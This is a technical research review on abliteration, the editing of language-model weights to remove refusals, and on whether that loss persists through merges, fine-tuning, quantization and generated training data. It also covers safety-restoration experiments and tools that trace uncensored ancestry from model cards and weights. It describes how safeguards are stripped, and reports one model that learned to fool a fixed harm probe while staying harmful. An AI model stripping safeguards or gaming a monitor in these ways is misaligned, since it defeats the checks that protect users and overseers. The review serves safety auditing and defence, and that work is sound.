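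Abliteration's task vector is probably also large enough to survive a merge. If a matrix writes about equally in all of 4,096 directions, deleting one of them changes the matrix by 1/√4096, or 1.6% of its size. The fine-tuned layers in the experiment differed from the original Gemma by a similar proportion at most, judging by the cosine similarities that Choudhary and colleagues report. Abliteration also puts all of its change into the direction that matters most for refusal, whereas fine-tuning spreads its changes over many directions. This comparison is approximate, because the models differ in size and no one has run the same four merges with an abliterated parent.

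### Merging as a way to restore safety

Some researchers merge models to restore safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) describes MergeAlign, which combines the task vector of a specialist model with that of an assistant trained for safety. In two specialist domains, the merged models matched the assistant on two safety benchmarks and lost little of their expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its pre-fine-tuning version restores much of the safety that fine-tuning accidentally removed.

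Both results make sense in terms of task vectors. A specialist model's training usually isn't directed against refusals, so the changes that make it an expert can largely coexist with those that make it safe. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its earlier self shrinks every change the fine-tuning made, including the damage. The owner of an abliterated model could use the same approach, but would have to know about the damage or test for it. An equal average with the original assistant would restore half of the refusal component.

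*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the same arithmetic can also produce an unaligned model, by subtracting the task vector of safety training from an assistant. The survey adds that aggressive subtraction often makes a model less fluent and less capable.

A merge can also lose some safety without losing many refusals. *AlignMerge* (2025) compares ordinary merges with their safety-trained parent on harmful and dual-use prompts. In a few cases, the merges gave borderline answers that a toxicity classifier didn't rate as severe, although internal measurements placed them far from the parent's answers. The paper's method constrains the merge to stay close to that parent in the respects that matter for safety, without copying its tendency to refuse whole topics such as protests. A hobbyist who uses the standard merge methods doesn't apply this constraint.

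### Whether the pretrained model is a floor

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that a merge of an assistant with its own pretrained model can never be less safe than the pretrained model. They found that such merges are less overconfident than the assistant and often more accurate than either parent. The merges also dilute the assistant's safety training, but they call the pretrained model the "Safety Floor" and argue that merging towards it adds no new danger because anyone can already download it.

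Their own measurements don't fully support this. They varied the assistant's share of the merge from 10% to 90% and tested the results on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language on which higher scores are safer.

| Model | Pretrained | Equal merge | 90% assistant | Assistant | Range of all nine merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 | 43.2–58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 82.8 | 57.8–59.3 |

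All nine Qwen merges scored below the supposed floor. The gap is at most 2.5 points, which could be chance, but it shows that the method doesn't guarantee a floor. The same paper's main finding is that a merge can be more accurate than both of its parents, so its behaviour isn't confined to the range between them, and there is no obvious reason why safety should be an exception.

The table also shows that most of the safety improvement is lost when the assistant's weights are even slightly diluted. With 90% of its weights from the assistant, the Gemma merge recovered only 35% of the difference in ToxiGen score between the pretrained model and the assistant. It recovered 98% of the difference on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions about format and length. In equal merges, the figures were close to zero for ToxiGen and 49% for IFEval. The choice of test may explain part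 of this gap. The ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from the pretrained model to the equal merge, which suggests that the test isn't sensitive to differences between these models. ToxiGen also measures toxic language rather than refusals.

The difference between the two tests weakens the claim that merging adds no new danger. If a merge gets the same safety score as the pretrained model but follows instructions much better, it is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Scores on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge changed much less and were at most 2.6 points higher in the merges than in the pretrained models. Any added risk would therefore come mostly from the merges' greater willingness and ability to follow instructions.

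The argument is weaker still for merges with an uncensored parent. The pretrained models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused about half of the harmful requests, while many abliterated models refuse far fewer. Averaging an abliterated model with an ordinary assistant may therefore produce a model that answers more harmful requests than the pretrained model both descend from.

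## What later fine-tuning and quantization do to removed refusals

A merge can restore part of an abliterated model's refusal component, because the other parent may still have it. Fine-tuning adds only new examples, and it changes the weights only where that helps the model fit them. Medical questions with helpful answers don't train a model to refuse, so a model fine-tuned on them from an uncensored parent should normally lack refusals too.

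### Why ordinary training leaves refusals missing

Let A be an edited matrix of an abliterated model, so that rᵀA = 0, and let F be everything that later fine-tuning adds to it. Then

rᵀ(A + F) = rᵀA + rᵀF = rᵀF.

The new model can write to the refusal direction r only to the extent that the fine-tuning taught it to. In each training step, the matrix takes in a list of activations a. The training program calculates a second list, g, which gives the rate at which the error would grow if each number in the matrix's output increased. It then adds −η g aᵀ to the matrix, where η is a small step size. The part of this change along r is

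−η (rᵀg) aᵀ.

If a training example's answer is helpful, shifting the activations towards refusal makes that answer less likely and increases the error. This makes rᵀg positive, so the training step moves the matrix slightly away from refusal. If the answer is a refusal, rᵀg is negative and the step moves the matrix towards refusal.

In real models, r may also carry information unrelated to refusal, so training can change the weights to write along it. Uncensored fine-tunes have no component set to zero, but similar reasoning applies to them. The change that overrode their refusals stays in the weights until a training example opposes it.

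The way hobbyists usually train also makes refusals more likely to stay removed, because an adapter leaves an abliterated parent's edit in place. Lin and colleagues found 562 uncensored models whose publishers stated how they had trained them. Of these, 523 were trained with methods that adjust only a small set of parameters, mostly LoRA adapters, and 39 with methods that update every weight.

### What could bring refusals back

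Instruction data often contains refusals like the ones Hartford filtered out of WizardLM's training data. A small proportion may be enough to restore refusals in an abliterated model. If 1% of a 50,000-example dataset is refusals, it contains 500 of them, about twice the number of safety examples Guo and colleagues used to eliminate unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But that model already refused most harmful requests, so an abliterated one might need more.

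Training on answers copied from an aligned assistant can have the same effect, but only if the assistant declined some of the questions. A set of mathematics problems solved by a cautious assistant contains its reasoning style but few or no refusals. The third possibility is that someone deliberately trains the model to be safe, though a person who chose an uncensored parent for its lack of refusals is unlikely to do this.

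### NeuralDaredevil and other published descendants

NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated is a well-documented case of training after abliteration. Maxime Labonne describes how he made it in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024). He started from his own Daredevil-8B, a DARE-TIES merge of many models. It had the highest MMLU score among models of its size on a public leaderboard, but after he abliterated it, its scores fell on every benchmark he ran. To repair the damage, he chose direct preference optimization (DPO) over more training on example answers, which he thought would probably make the model worse.

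DPO needs two answers to each question, a preferred one, y₊, and a rejected one, y₋. Training reduces

L = −log σ(β [log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))]),

where p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, relative to where each started. For NeuralDaredevil, the starting point p₀ is the abliterated model. If none of the pairs involves a harmful request, the loss gives the model no reason to start refusing such requests.

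The extra training recovered most of the lost performance, except on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Labonne suggests that the preference data needed more mathematics. NeuralDaredevil shows that people do train abliterated models further to make them more capable. Labonne calls the finished model "fully uncensored" but gives no refusal counts from before and after the DPO stage, so the claim that DPO did not bring refusals back rests on his description.

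DPO can also remove refusals, if harmful answers are the preferred ones. *ToxicHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*, a model card by joey00072, describes the model as OpenHermes-2.5 plus a dataset called toxic-dpo, and lists OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B as its base model. Lin and colleagues class both models as uncensored. In their tests, ToxicHermes responded to 51 of 55 harmful prompts (92.73%), and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of its replies at 4.84 out of 5.

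This response rate is weak evidence of inheritance, because the toxic data could have produced it from almost any parent. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct on 400 conversations, 80 of them from a later version of toxic-dpo. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), the average score of its answers to harmful prompts rose from 0.11 to 0.86. They trained the model to imitate the answers instead of using DPO, but the result shows that a small amount of toxic data can undo an aligned model's safety training.

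More recent descendants come from people who want uncensored models that reason well. *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking Claude 4.6 Opus Heretic Uncensored DISTILL* (2026), a listing by the model host Featherless, describes a small model that its publisher, DavidAU, uncensored before fine-tuning it on reasoning data. The stated purpose of this order was "to ensure consistent behavior". Judging by its name, a larger model in Featherless' *Qwen3.5 27B heretic v2 Opus 4.6 Distilled* (2026) also has an abliterated parent. Its maker trained it on 12,822 reasoning, logic and coding examples generated by Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. Neither listing gives a refusal count. Both models learned from the answers of an assistant that refuses harmful requests, but reasoning and coding examples probably contain few refusals to copy.

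### Telling inheritance from a side effect

A fine-tuned model may answer harmful requests even if it has no uncensored ancestor. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning an aligned model can weaken its safety even when the data is harmless. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes how a well-meaning developer could adapt an open-weight model to some task, unintentionally remove its safeguards and publish the result, which malicious users could then run. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) still treats lower refusal rates as a known result of fine-tuning on specialist data.

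The size of the effect varies widely. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made the model answer most harmful prompts, but LoRA training on them did not. When the Zurich and Tübingen researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B Instruct on 400 harmless conversations, the model's harm score rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. Featherless' *Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 Claude 4.5 Opus High Reasoning Distill Heretic Abliterated* (2025) gives unverified figures for the reverse order, in which abliteration comes after fine-tuning. The model was apparently fine-tuned on Claude's reasoning first, and it still refused 98 of 100 prompts before its publisher abliterated it and 14 afterward.

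Some official releases barely refuse harmful requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) excludes Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 from its experiments because the unmodified model refuses only 16% to 18% of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the same model complies with about 70% of a benchmark of harmful prompts. A fine-tune of this model could therefore answer most harmful prompts even if no one had removed refusals from any of its ancestors.

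The census by Lin and colleagues also can't settle whether missing refusals persist. Their classifier is more likely to label a model "uncensored" if its parent is uncensored, which assumes persistence and so can't be evidence for it. The parents of the fine-tunes they tested mostly refused, so most of these fine-tunes must have lost their refusals through their own training.

A controlled comparison needs four models. Take an intact assistant B and its abliterated version A, and fine-tune both on the same ordinary data to get B′ and A′. If R is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, then

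- R(B) − R(B′) is the side effect of the fine-tuning,
- R(B′) − R(A′) is the difference that the abliterated parent makes, and
- R(A′) − R(A) is the amount of refusal that came back.

Suppose the original model B refuses 90% of the prompts and its abliterated version A refuses 10%. After the same fine-tuning, B′ refuses 70% and A′ refuses 12%. Fine-tuning lowered B's refusal rate by 20 points and raised A's by only 2, and the abliterated parent accounts for the 58-point gap between B′ and A′. If B′ had refused just 15%, the choice of parent would have mattered little, because fine-tuning would have removed most refusals anyway. Chance differences between runs can be large, so each fine-tuning run should be repeated several times.

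Outsiders can apply this test to a published model only if they know its training data. Otherwise, the nearest substitute is to compare the model with other fine-tunes of the same intact assistant on similar subjects.

### Attempts to restore safety

The studies of abliteration discussed so far mostly measured refusals right after the edit. But in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the researchers abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct, tried to make it safe again, and then fine-tuned the repaired versions.

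Their main method uses probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether the text it is producing is harmful. As the model writes answers, the probe scores its activations, and training shifts them towards ones the probe scores as harmless. Another term in the loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to what they were. For comparison, they also tried DPO, with harmless answers as the preferred ones. The table shows average harm scores on 40 harmful prompts.

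| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Harm score |
|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.09 |
| Abliterated | 0.76 |
| Abliterated, then DPO on 750 pairs | 0.52 |
| Abliterated, then DPO on 5,000 pairs | 0.59 |
| Abliterated, then trained against one fixed probe | 0.53 |
| Abliterated, then trained against one continually updated probe | 0.22 |
| Abliterated, then trained against 16 continually updated probes | 0.05 |

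A model can easily learn to pass a fixed probe without becoming safer. All of the model's activations shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model still gave harmful answers. Updating the probe after each training step prevented this.

DPO worked much better on another model in the same study. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, went from 0.73 to 0.11 after training on 5,000 pairs, while the abliterated Llama stayed at 0.59. Abliteration may make this kind of repair harder, but the two models differ in many other ways. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to reverse an accidental loss, but their examples and measurements were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

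The models repaired with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of them described a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others produced broken text or instructions with the important parts missing. A test that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" would count close to 100% of these models' replies as answers. Other models show the same problem. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a refusal test and an automatic safety judge disagreed on roughly a tenth of about 91,000 replies, and in 92% of those cases the reply contained no recognisable refusal but the judge rated it safe. Anyone measuring whether refusals come back therefore needs to score harmfulness separately.

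The repairs were also fragile. LoRA training on the same 400 harmless conversations, which had barely affected the original assistant, raised the harm score of the model repaired with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The score of a model whose probe the researchers had refitted from scratch at every step rose from 0.08 to 0.91. (These scores come from a newer version of the judge, so they differ slightly from those in the table.) The researchers suggest that further training easily overrides the repair because the repair is only a small update on top of the abliterated weights, but they didn't test this.

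This experiment is close to the comparison of four models. Fine-tuning on the same harmless data left a model with an intact parent safe, but it made models with an abliterated ancestor about as harmful as that ancestor had been. However, the abliterated branch had been repaired first, and the researchers didn't fine-tune the unrepaired abliterated model on the same conversations. The original assistant's safety also came from Meta's full post-training, while the repairs came from at most 50 training steps, so the difference could reflect how thorough the safety training was as well as the abliteration.

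Abliterating the models again had much less effect than harmless fine-tuning. It changed the scores of those trained against updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07, compared with a rise from 0.09 to 0.76 in the original assistant. Removing a refusal direction has little effect on these models because they don't rely on refusing.

Someone who knows that a model has an abliterated parent could also try to put the missing component back directly. Let B be a matrix of the original assistant, so the abliterated parent has B − r rᵀB and its fine-tuned child has B − r rᵀB + F. Adding r rᵀB to the child gives

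(B − r rᵀB + F) + r rᵀB = B + F.

Subtracting the abliterated parent's weights from the original model's gives the difference that abliteration made. Adding that difference to the child's weights produces the original model plus the child's fine-tuning, with no further training. It is uncertain whether the resulting model refuses as often as the original, because the fine-tuning may itself have weakened refusals and was done on a model that lacked them. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes a related repair for models that lost refusals through specialist fine-tuning, in which the original model's refusal direction is transferred into the fine-tuned weights.

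### Quantized copies

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited number of levels. An abliteration survives this almost intact, even though it changes most weights by less than the distance between two levels, because the average change over thousands of weights stays nearly the same. Suppose the levels are 0.10 apart and the edit lowers each weight by 0.01. About one weight in ten then rounds to a different level, and each of those drops by 0.10, so the average change is still about 0.01.

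Rounding the toy matrix from the explanation of abliteration adds a small error along r. After the edit, the matrix had the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). Rounding to the nearest half gives (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5). With r = (0.6, 0.8), the component along r becomes (0.2, −0.2), compared with (2, 3) before the edit. The error is unrelated to the original component and gives the model no information about when to refuse. In a real matrix, if sixteen evenly spaced levels cover five standard deviations of the weights, the error along r should be about a tenth as large as the component that abliteration removed.

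Lin and colleagues tested 12 randomly chosen compressed models, and the models they came from, on 55 prompts. The compressed models answered an average of 68.11% of the prompts, compared with 71.90% for their sources. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the replies at 4.39 out of 5 for the compressed models and 4.47 for their sources. The difference in response rate is about two prompts, too small in a sample of this size to show that compression restores refusals.

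Some hobbyists save memory by fine-tuning on top of a quantized parent, a method called QLoRA. Labonne used it for NeuralDaredevil's DPO stage, and Lin and colleagues counted 134 uncensored models made this way. Since the quantized parent still lacks refusals, fine-tuning starts from much the same behaviour as it would with the full-precision version.

### Descent through generated data

A model can also pass on its lack of refusals by generating training data for another model. The new model is trained to imitate the first model's answers, including its answers to harmful requests. Unlike the parents in a merge, which normally need matching weight shapes and a common ancestor, these two models need neither.

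In a controlled example, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on harmful answers to compare fine-tuning with abliteration. They generated the answers with Mistral 7B Instruct because it seldom refused. About ten minutes of LoRA training on one processor disabled most of Llama's refusals. Llama acquired this trait from another company's model without receiving any of its weights. Mistral 7B Instruct was an official release, so even this route doesn't require a deliberately uncensored model.

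The training was easy, but Arditi and colleagues note that creating a good set of harmful questions and answers takes considerable effort. An uncensored model can do most of that work. Lin and colleagues found 11 toxic datasets whose publishers credited an uncensored model. The true number may be higher, because the count depends on publishers naming the model they used. The count also leaves out harmless datasets, such as coding exercises or stories, which an uncensored model can also write. The Llama experiment doesn't address whether training on harmless text of that kind weakens a model's refusals.

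## What model cards disclose and how an undeclared ancestor can be found

People who download a merge or a fine-tune usually learn about its ancestors from the model card, if they learn about them at all. Publishers can make missing refusals easy or hard to discover. It helps to distinguish four degrees of disclosure:

- Stated: the publisher writes on the card that someone removed refusals from the model or from one of its ancestors.
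- Named: the publisher writes nothing about refusals, but the model's own name or a direct parent's name contains a sign such as "abliterated".
- Traceable: the uncensored ancestor appears only when a reader follows the recorded family tree further back.
- Hidden: no public record leads to the uncensored ancestor.

Disclosure can become less complete over the generations even if nobody hides anything. Suppose someone merges a model called Nightjar-abliterated with another, calls the result Nightjar-Tales and lists both parents, so the uncensored ancestor is named. If another person fine-tunes Nightjar-Tales and correctly enters it as the parent, the ancestor is traceable but not named on the new model's page. If the Nightjar-Tales page later disappears, as some pages do, the ancestor is hidden. For example, the account Triangle104 had published 936 of the copies that 10a Labs counted, but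 its profile and models were gone from the Hub before the census came out.

### What publishers usually write

Among the 67% of models on the Hub that have a card, Laufer and colleagues found a median length of 238 words and a minimum of 11 characters. Cards tend to get shorter from parent to descendant and contain more templated and automatically generated text. The merging program MergeKit generates some of this text. Its cards typically open with "This is a merge of pre-trained language models created using mergekit" and then list the method, the parents and the settings. They record a merge's parents better than many people would by hand, but the standard text doesn't mention refusals.

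The fields that describe a model's origin are often empty. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that publishers had left more than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse (fine-tuning, merging and so on) blank. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Filling the gaps raised the number of lineages they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788. The program wouldn't help much with abliteration, which changes a model's weights but doesn't need to change any setting in the configuration file.

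Publishers often have a legal reason to respect the parent model's licence, yet Ajibode and colleagues found incompatible terms in about 35% of the licence patterns they observed. The most common problem was a change from a non-commercial licence to a commercial one. Publishers are unlikely to pass on a note about missing refusals more reliably than they pass on licence terms.

The censuses show what publishers disclose about models that are mostly easy to recognise as uncensored. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique used for 21% of originals, and it couldn't determine the base model for 6.3% of all entries, mainly because these were copies of models with invented names and an empty base-model field. Lin and colleagues report that 16.5% of their uncensored models carry a "not for all audiences" mark, which they treat as Hugging Face's flag for models that violate its content policy. The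 mark warns about content in general, so it doesn't show whether a model still refuses to help with a weapon.

Lin and colleagues also searched tags and descriptions for words describing each model's purpose. They found terms for general uncensored content in 44% of the models. Nearly all the others had terms for more specific uses, such as erotic role-play. These figures probably overstate disclosure among uncensored models as a whole, because the team found most of its candidates by searching for such words.

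### Six cards compared

These degrees are easier to see on real cards. *L3.3 MS Nevoria 70b 6.0bpw exl2* is a quantized copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama merge, and *L3 R1 Framework 70B* is another merge of the same size. *ToxicHermes* is joey00072's fine-tune on a toxic dataset. TroyDoesAI's *Abliterated-Merge-WIP* is an apparently unfinished Llama merge. *MN Sappho a 12B* and *MN Starlight Sylph 12B* are merges of 12-billion-parameter models from the Mistral Nemo family. *MN Starlight Sylph 12B* has no known uncensored ancestor and is included for contrast.

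| Model | Sign in its own name | Sign in a direct parent's name | What the publisher wrote about refusals | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L3.3 MS Nevoria 70b 6.0bpw exl2* | None | "lorablated" | Why the merge uses a base without refusals | Stated |
| *L3 R1 Framework 70B* | None | "ablated", "Uncensored", "abliterated", "lorablated" | Nothing | Named |
| *ToxicHermes* | "Toxic" | None | Nothing | Named |
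| TroyDoesAI's merge | "Abliterated" | No parents listed | Nothing | Named |
| *MN Sappho a 12B* | None | None | Nothing | Traceable |
| *MN Starlight Sylph 12B* | None | None | It "has not been decensored" and may refuse | No uncensored ancestor known |

Even the most open of these cards takes some knowledge to understand. "Lorablated" apparently means that someone applied the abliteration with a LoRA adapter, and a search for "abliterated" would miss the term. According to the Nevoria card, subtracting the lorablated base from the other models during the merge has a "weight twisting" effect, which differs from simply removing refusals. Readers can learn from the card that one ancestor lacks refusals, but not how often the finished merge refuses. That rate is hard to guess because parents that were not abliterated can restore the refusal component when the abliterated model is the base.

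The names of all four parents of *L3 R1 Framework 70B* indicate that they lack refusals, so the merge had little to restore refusals from. The card opens with MergeKit's sentence about "pre-trained language models", and a reader who doesn't know the terms in the parents' names may take the model for an ordinary merge of reasoning models.

Joey00072's card for *ToxicHermes* lists the parent, the dataset and the training settings but doesn't state their effect on refusals, which a reader can work out by looking up the dataset. But the tags include "rlhf" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method that companies often use to make models safer and that Lin and colleagues accepted as evidence of safety training when they labelled ordinary models. The model's name also indicates only one possible cause of the missing refusals. The parent, OpenHermes-2.5, may be another, because Lin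 and colleagues class it as uncensored too, though nothing in its name indicates this.

TroyDoesAI uploaded about 16 gigabytes of weights with a 31-byte model card, about 31 characters of text. The file list contains no merge recipe either. The model's name is the only public sign that anyone removed refusals, and readers can't tell from it whether TroyDoesAI merged abliterated models or abliterated the finished merge. If someone used this model in another merge under a new name and didn't list it as a parent, its role as an ancestor would be hidden.

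The publisher of *MN Sappho a 12B* listed all five models that went into it, as the card format asks. One of them, DarkCamelot_2, is itself a merge with an abliterated model as its base. Featherless' listing for that base, *Mistral Nemo abliterated Nemo Pro v2*, describes a merge of three models, including Dolphin 2.9.3 and an abliterated version of Mistral's own assistant. A reader has to go back two generations to find the word "abliterated" and three to reach the edited assistant. Sappho may still refuse normally, because other models were added at each stage and could have restored much of the refusal component.

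The remark on *MN Starlight Sylph 12B* suggests that its publisher expected users to see refusals as a drawback. People who remove refusals on purpose therefore often have a reason to advertise it. That reason is absent when a model inherits its lack of refusals from a parent that somebody chose for its prose.

Six hand-picked cards can't show how common each degree of disclosure is. Stated and named cases are the easiest to find by searching, and auditing cards can't reveal hidden ones. Estimating the shares to within about five percentage points would require a random sample of roughly 400 descendants whose uncensored ancestry is known from evidence other than their cards.

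### Muah.AI and models behind applications

People who use a model through an application may never see its card. Muah.AI is an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. According to Lin and colleagues, it ran quantized copies of Dolphin 2.8 and Dolphin 2.9 but showed them to users as "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", labels that indicate sexual content but not the original models. They found the original names by reading users' discussions on Discord. They think Muah.AI wanted to conceal where the models came from, though a company might also prefer short names for its menu.

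The case shows that a fully disclosed model can become hidden from the people who talk to it, because the weights stay on the company's servers, where users can't inspect them. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications that appeared to offer uncensored text generation. They monitored network traffic, checked settings pages and read discussions, but could identify models behind only 65 of the applications.

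### Inferring an ancestor from public records

Lin and colleagues built their census with a program called UFinder, which represents models and datasets as points in a graph and draws an arrow from each point to anything made from it. The arrows cover fine-tuning, merging, abliteration, compression and plain copying. They also connect a dataset to its source datasets or to the model that generated it, so the graph can link two models that share no weights.

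UFinder first turns the information about each point into a long list of numbers. This includes the text of the card, the named parents and datasets, and any parent's name in the configuration file, which can contain one even if the card doesn't. The configuration file that Ajibode and colleagues reproduce for a model called rockchatbot contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small.

UFinder then combines each point's numbers with those of its neighbours. For a point v,

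h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ,

where the sum runs over v and its neighbours u, hᵤ is the list of numbers for u, W is a matrix the program learns in training, and αᵥᵤ is the weight it gives to u. A final step converts h′ᵥ into a probability that the model is uncensored. For *ToxicHermes*, the card never mentions missing refusals, but the links to an uncensored parent and a toxic dataset both point to them.

Lin and colleagues trained and tested UFinder on 1,218 uncensored models and 1,218 ordinary ones, always testing on models left out of the training. They compared it with several alternatives:

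| Method | Accuracy on labelled models |
|---|---|
| Searching the card and tags for words such as "uncensored" | 74.18% |
| Asking Llama 3.3 70B to judge from the same information | 85.43% |
| Passing labels along the links between models and datasets | 86.95% |
| UFinder without the datasets | 98.32% |
| UFinder | 98.85% |

The keyword search apparently misses almost no uncensored models, although its published recall seems to imply that it misses a quarter. Its published accuracy, precision and recall look like averages of separate scores for uncensored and ordinary models, and they are consistent with each other only if nearly all of its errors were of one kind. Those errors can't have been missed uncensored models, because at least 866 of the 1,218 carried an "uncensored" tag. The keyword search must therefore have found more than 99% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged about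 half of the ordinary ones, some of which presumably have cards that use the keywords in a warning. UFinder does better in this test because it raises far fewer false alarms, which doesn't show that it can find undeclared descendants.

The labels also make the test easier than the real task. The uncensored examples were all publicly known as such, and the ordinary ones came from companies and other organisations that described their safety training. A classifier could do well by learning to tell a hobbyist's page from a company's. A hobbyist's merge that still refuses requests as an ordinary model does belongs to neither group, so the test doesn't show how UFinder would classify it. Lin and colleagues also didn't test a classifier trained on the card text alone, so it is unclear how much of the 98.85% comes from the links.

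UFinder's mistakes show how much it depends on a model's description and links. It missed OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored, despite the word "uncensored" in the name, because the model had neither. It wrongly flagged Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored because the model's card warns about the risks of its output.

The method becomes weaker with each generation. Each round of the calculation carries information across one link, so a great-grandparent's influence needs at least three rounds and mixes with that of other ancestors on the way. A single missing link cuts it off. UFinder can also classify only the models in its graph, most of which Lin and colleagues found by keyword, so a model like *MN Sappho a 12B* might never enter it. If it did, an "uncensored" label would mean that its relatives look uncensored, since UFinder doesn't test how a model behaves.

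### Comparing weights

A model's weights hold evidence of its ancestry that doesn't depend on what its publisher writes. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights stay much closer to its ancestor's than chance could explain. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to check for this similarity without downloading whole models. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7B model and stores the result as a fingerprint.

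For each matrix it samples, modelDNA reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. The block positions depend only on the matrix's function, layer and size, so two models of the same shape are sampled in the same places. modelDNA mainly compares the samples by cosine similarity. A quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The fingerprint also records how widely the weights vary in each layer, certain small sets of scaling factors, and singular values, which describe a matrix's overall structure and stay the same if someone rotates it. modelDNA uses these measurements to estimate the probability of descent. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved.

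Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, with eight candidates for each. It picked the right parent every time and reported no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a true match was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. The samples are small enough that the false-match rate could still be almost 3% and the detection rate as low as about 80%. These limits assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't quite, since the same models appear in several of them.

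Other researchers have developed similar fingerprints, and modelDNA combines several of their signals. Such results need to be compared with those for unrelated models, as a dispute in 2025 shows. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the variation curves of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's.

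Identifying a model's family isn't enough to find an uncensored ancestor. modelDNA correctly traced Dolphin 2.9, one of the 13 test cases, to its parent, but the match contains no information about refusals. An abliterated model would be even harder to distinguish from the original. The edit changes a typical matrix by only about 1.6% of its size, so the old and new versions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999. One ordinary fine-tune in the benchmark scored 0.9998 against its parent, and modelDNA misclassified it as a quantized copy. It might easily do the same with an abliterated model.

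#### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Given a list of candidates, ModelDNA can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Suppose two weights are 0.50 and 0.20 in the common base, 0.54 and 0.20 in the first fine-tuned parent, 0.48 and 0.24 in the second, and 0.522 and 0.212 in the merge. Subtracting the base leaves changes of (0.04, 0) and (−0.02, 0.04) for the parents and (0.022, 0.012) for the merge. Only the second parent changed the second weight, so its share is 0.012/0.04 = 0.3. The first parent's share is then (0.022 + 0.3 × 0.02)/0.04 = 0.7. The program estimates the shares that best fit about half a million weights at once.

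The base model has to be subtracted because merge parents are too similar for a calculation on their raw weights to separate them. Their task vectors, the differences left after subtraction, usually point in very different directions.

Bin Adil and Aamir compared the program's results with published recipes. For NeuralPipe, they recovered almost exactly how the proportions of the two parents change across the layers. For Monarch-7B, a DARE-TIES merge of three models, the published shares are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge, because the mixture must remove at least 30% of the difference that the best single parent leaves unexplained. DARE's random deletions kept the figure at 22%. An unrelated sibling can produce about 25% by chance, so a lower threshold would lead to false reports of merging.

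The list of candidates matters more than any threshold. When the list included Monarch-7B, an ancestor of AlphaMonarch-7B, the program gave it a share of 1.000. When the list contained only earlier ancestors, one grandparent received a share of 0.44, which doesn't match any actual recipe. The automatic scan also left AlphaMonarch unresolved, because all of its ancestors belong to the Mistral family. A hidden uncensored parent would usually present the same problem, since merges normally combine models from one family. ModelDNA's reference collection contains 37 foundation models, so someone looking for such a parent would first have to add the uncensored models that people are likely to have used.

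#### Looking for one particular edit

A narrower calculation should work better for abliteration. Let B be a matrix of the original assistant, A the same matrix in an abliterated version and C the one in a suspected descendant. With D = A − B for the edit, the fraction of it that C contains is

λ = ⟨C − B, D⟩ / ⟨D, D⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. If C is a fine-tune of A, then C − B = D + F, where F is the effect of the fine-tuning. As long as F has little to do with D, λ is close to 1. For a fine-tune of the original it is close to 0, and each equal merge with an intact model halves it.

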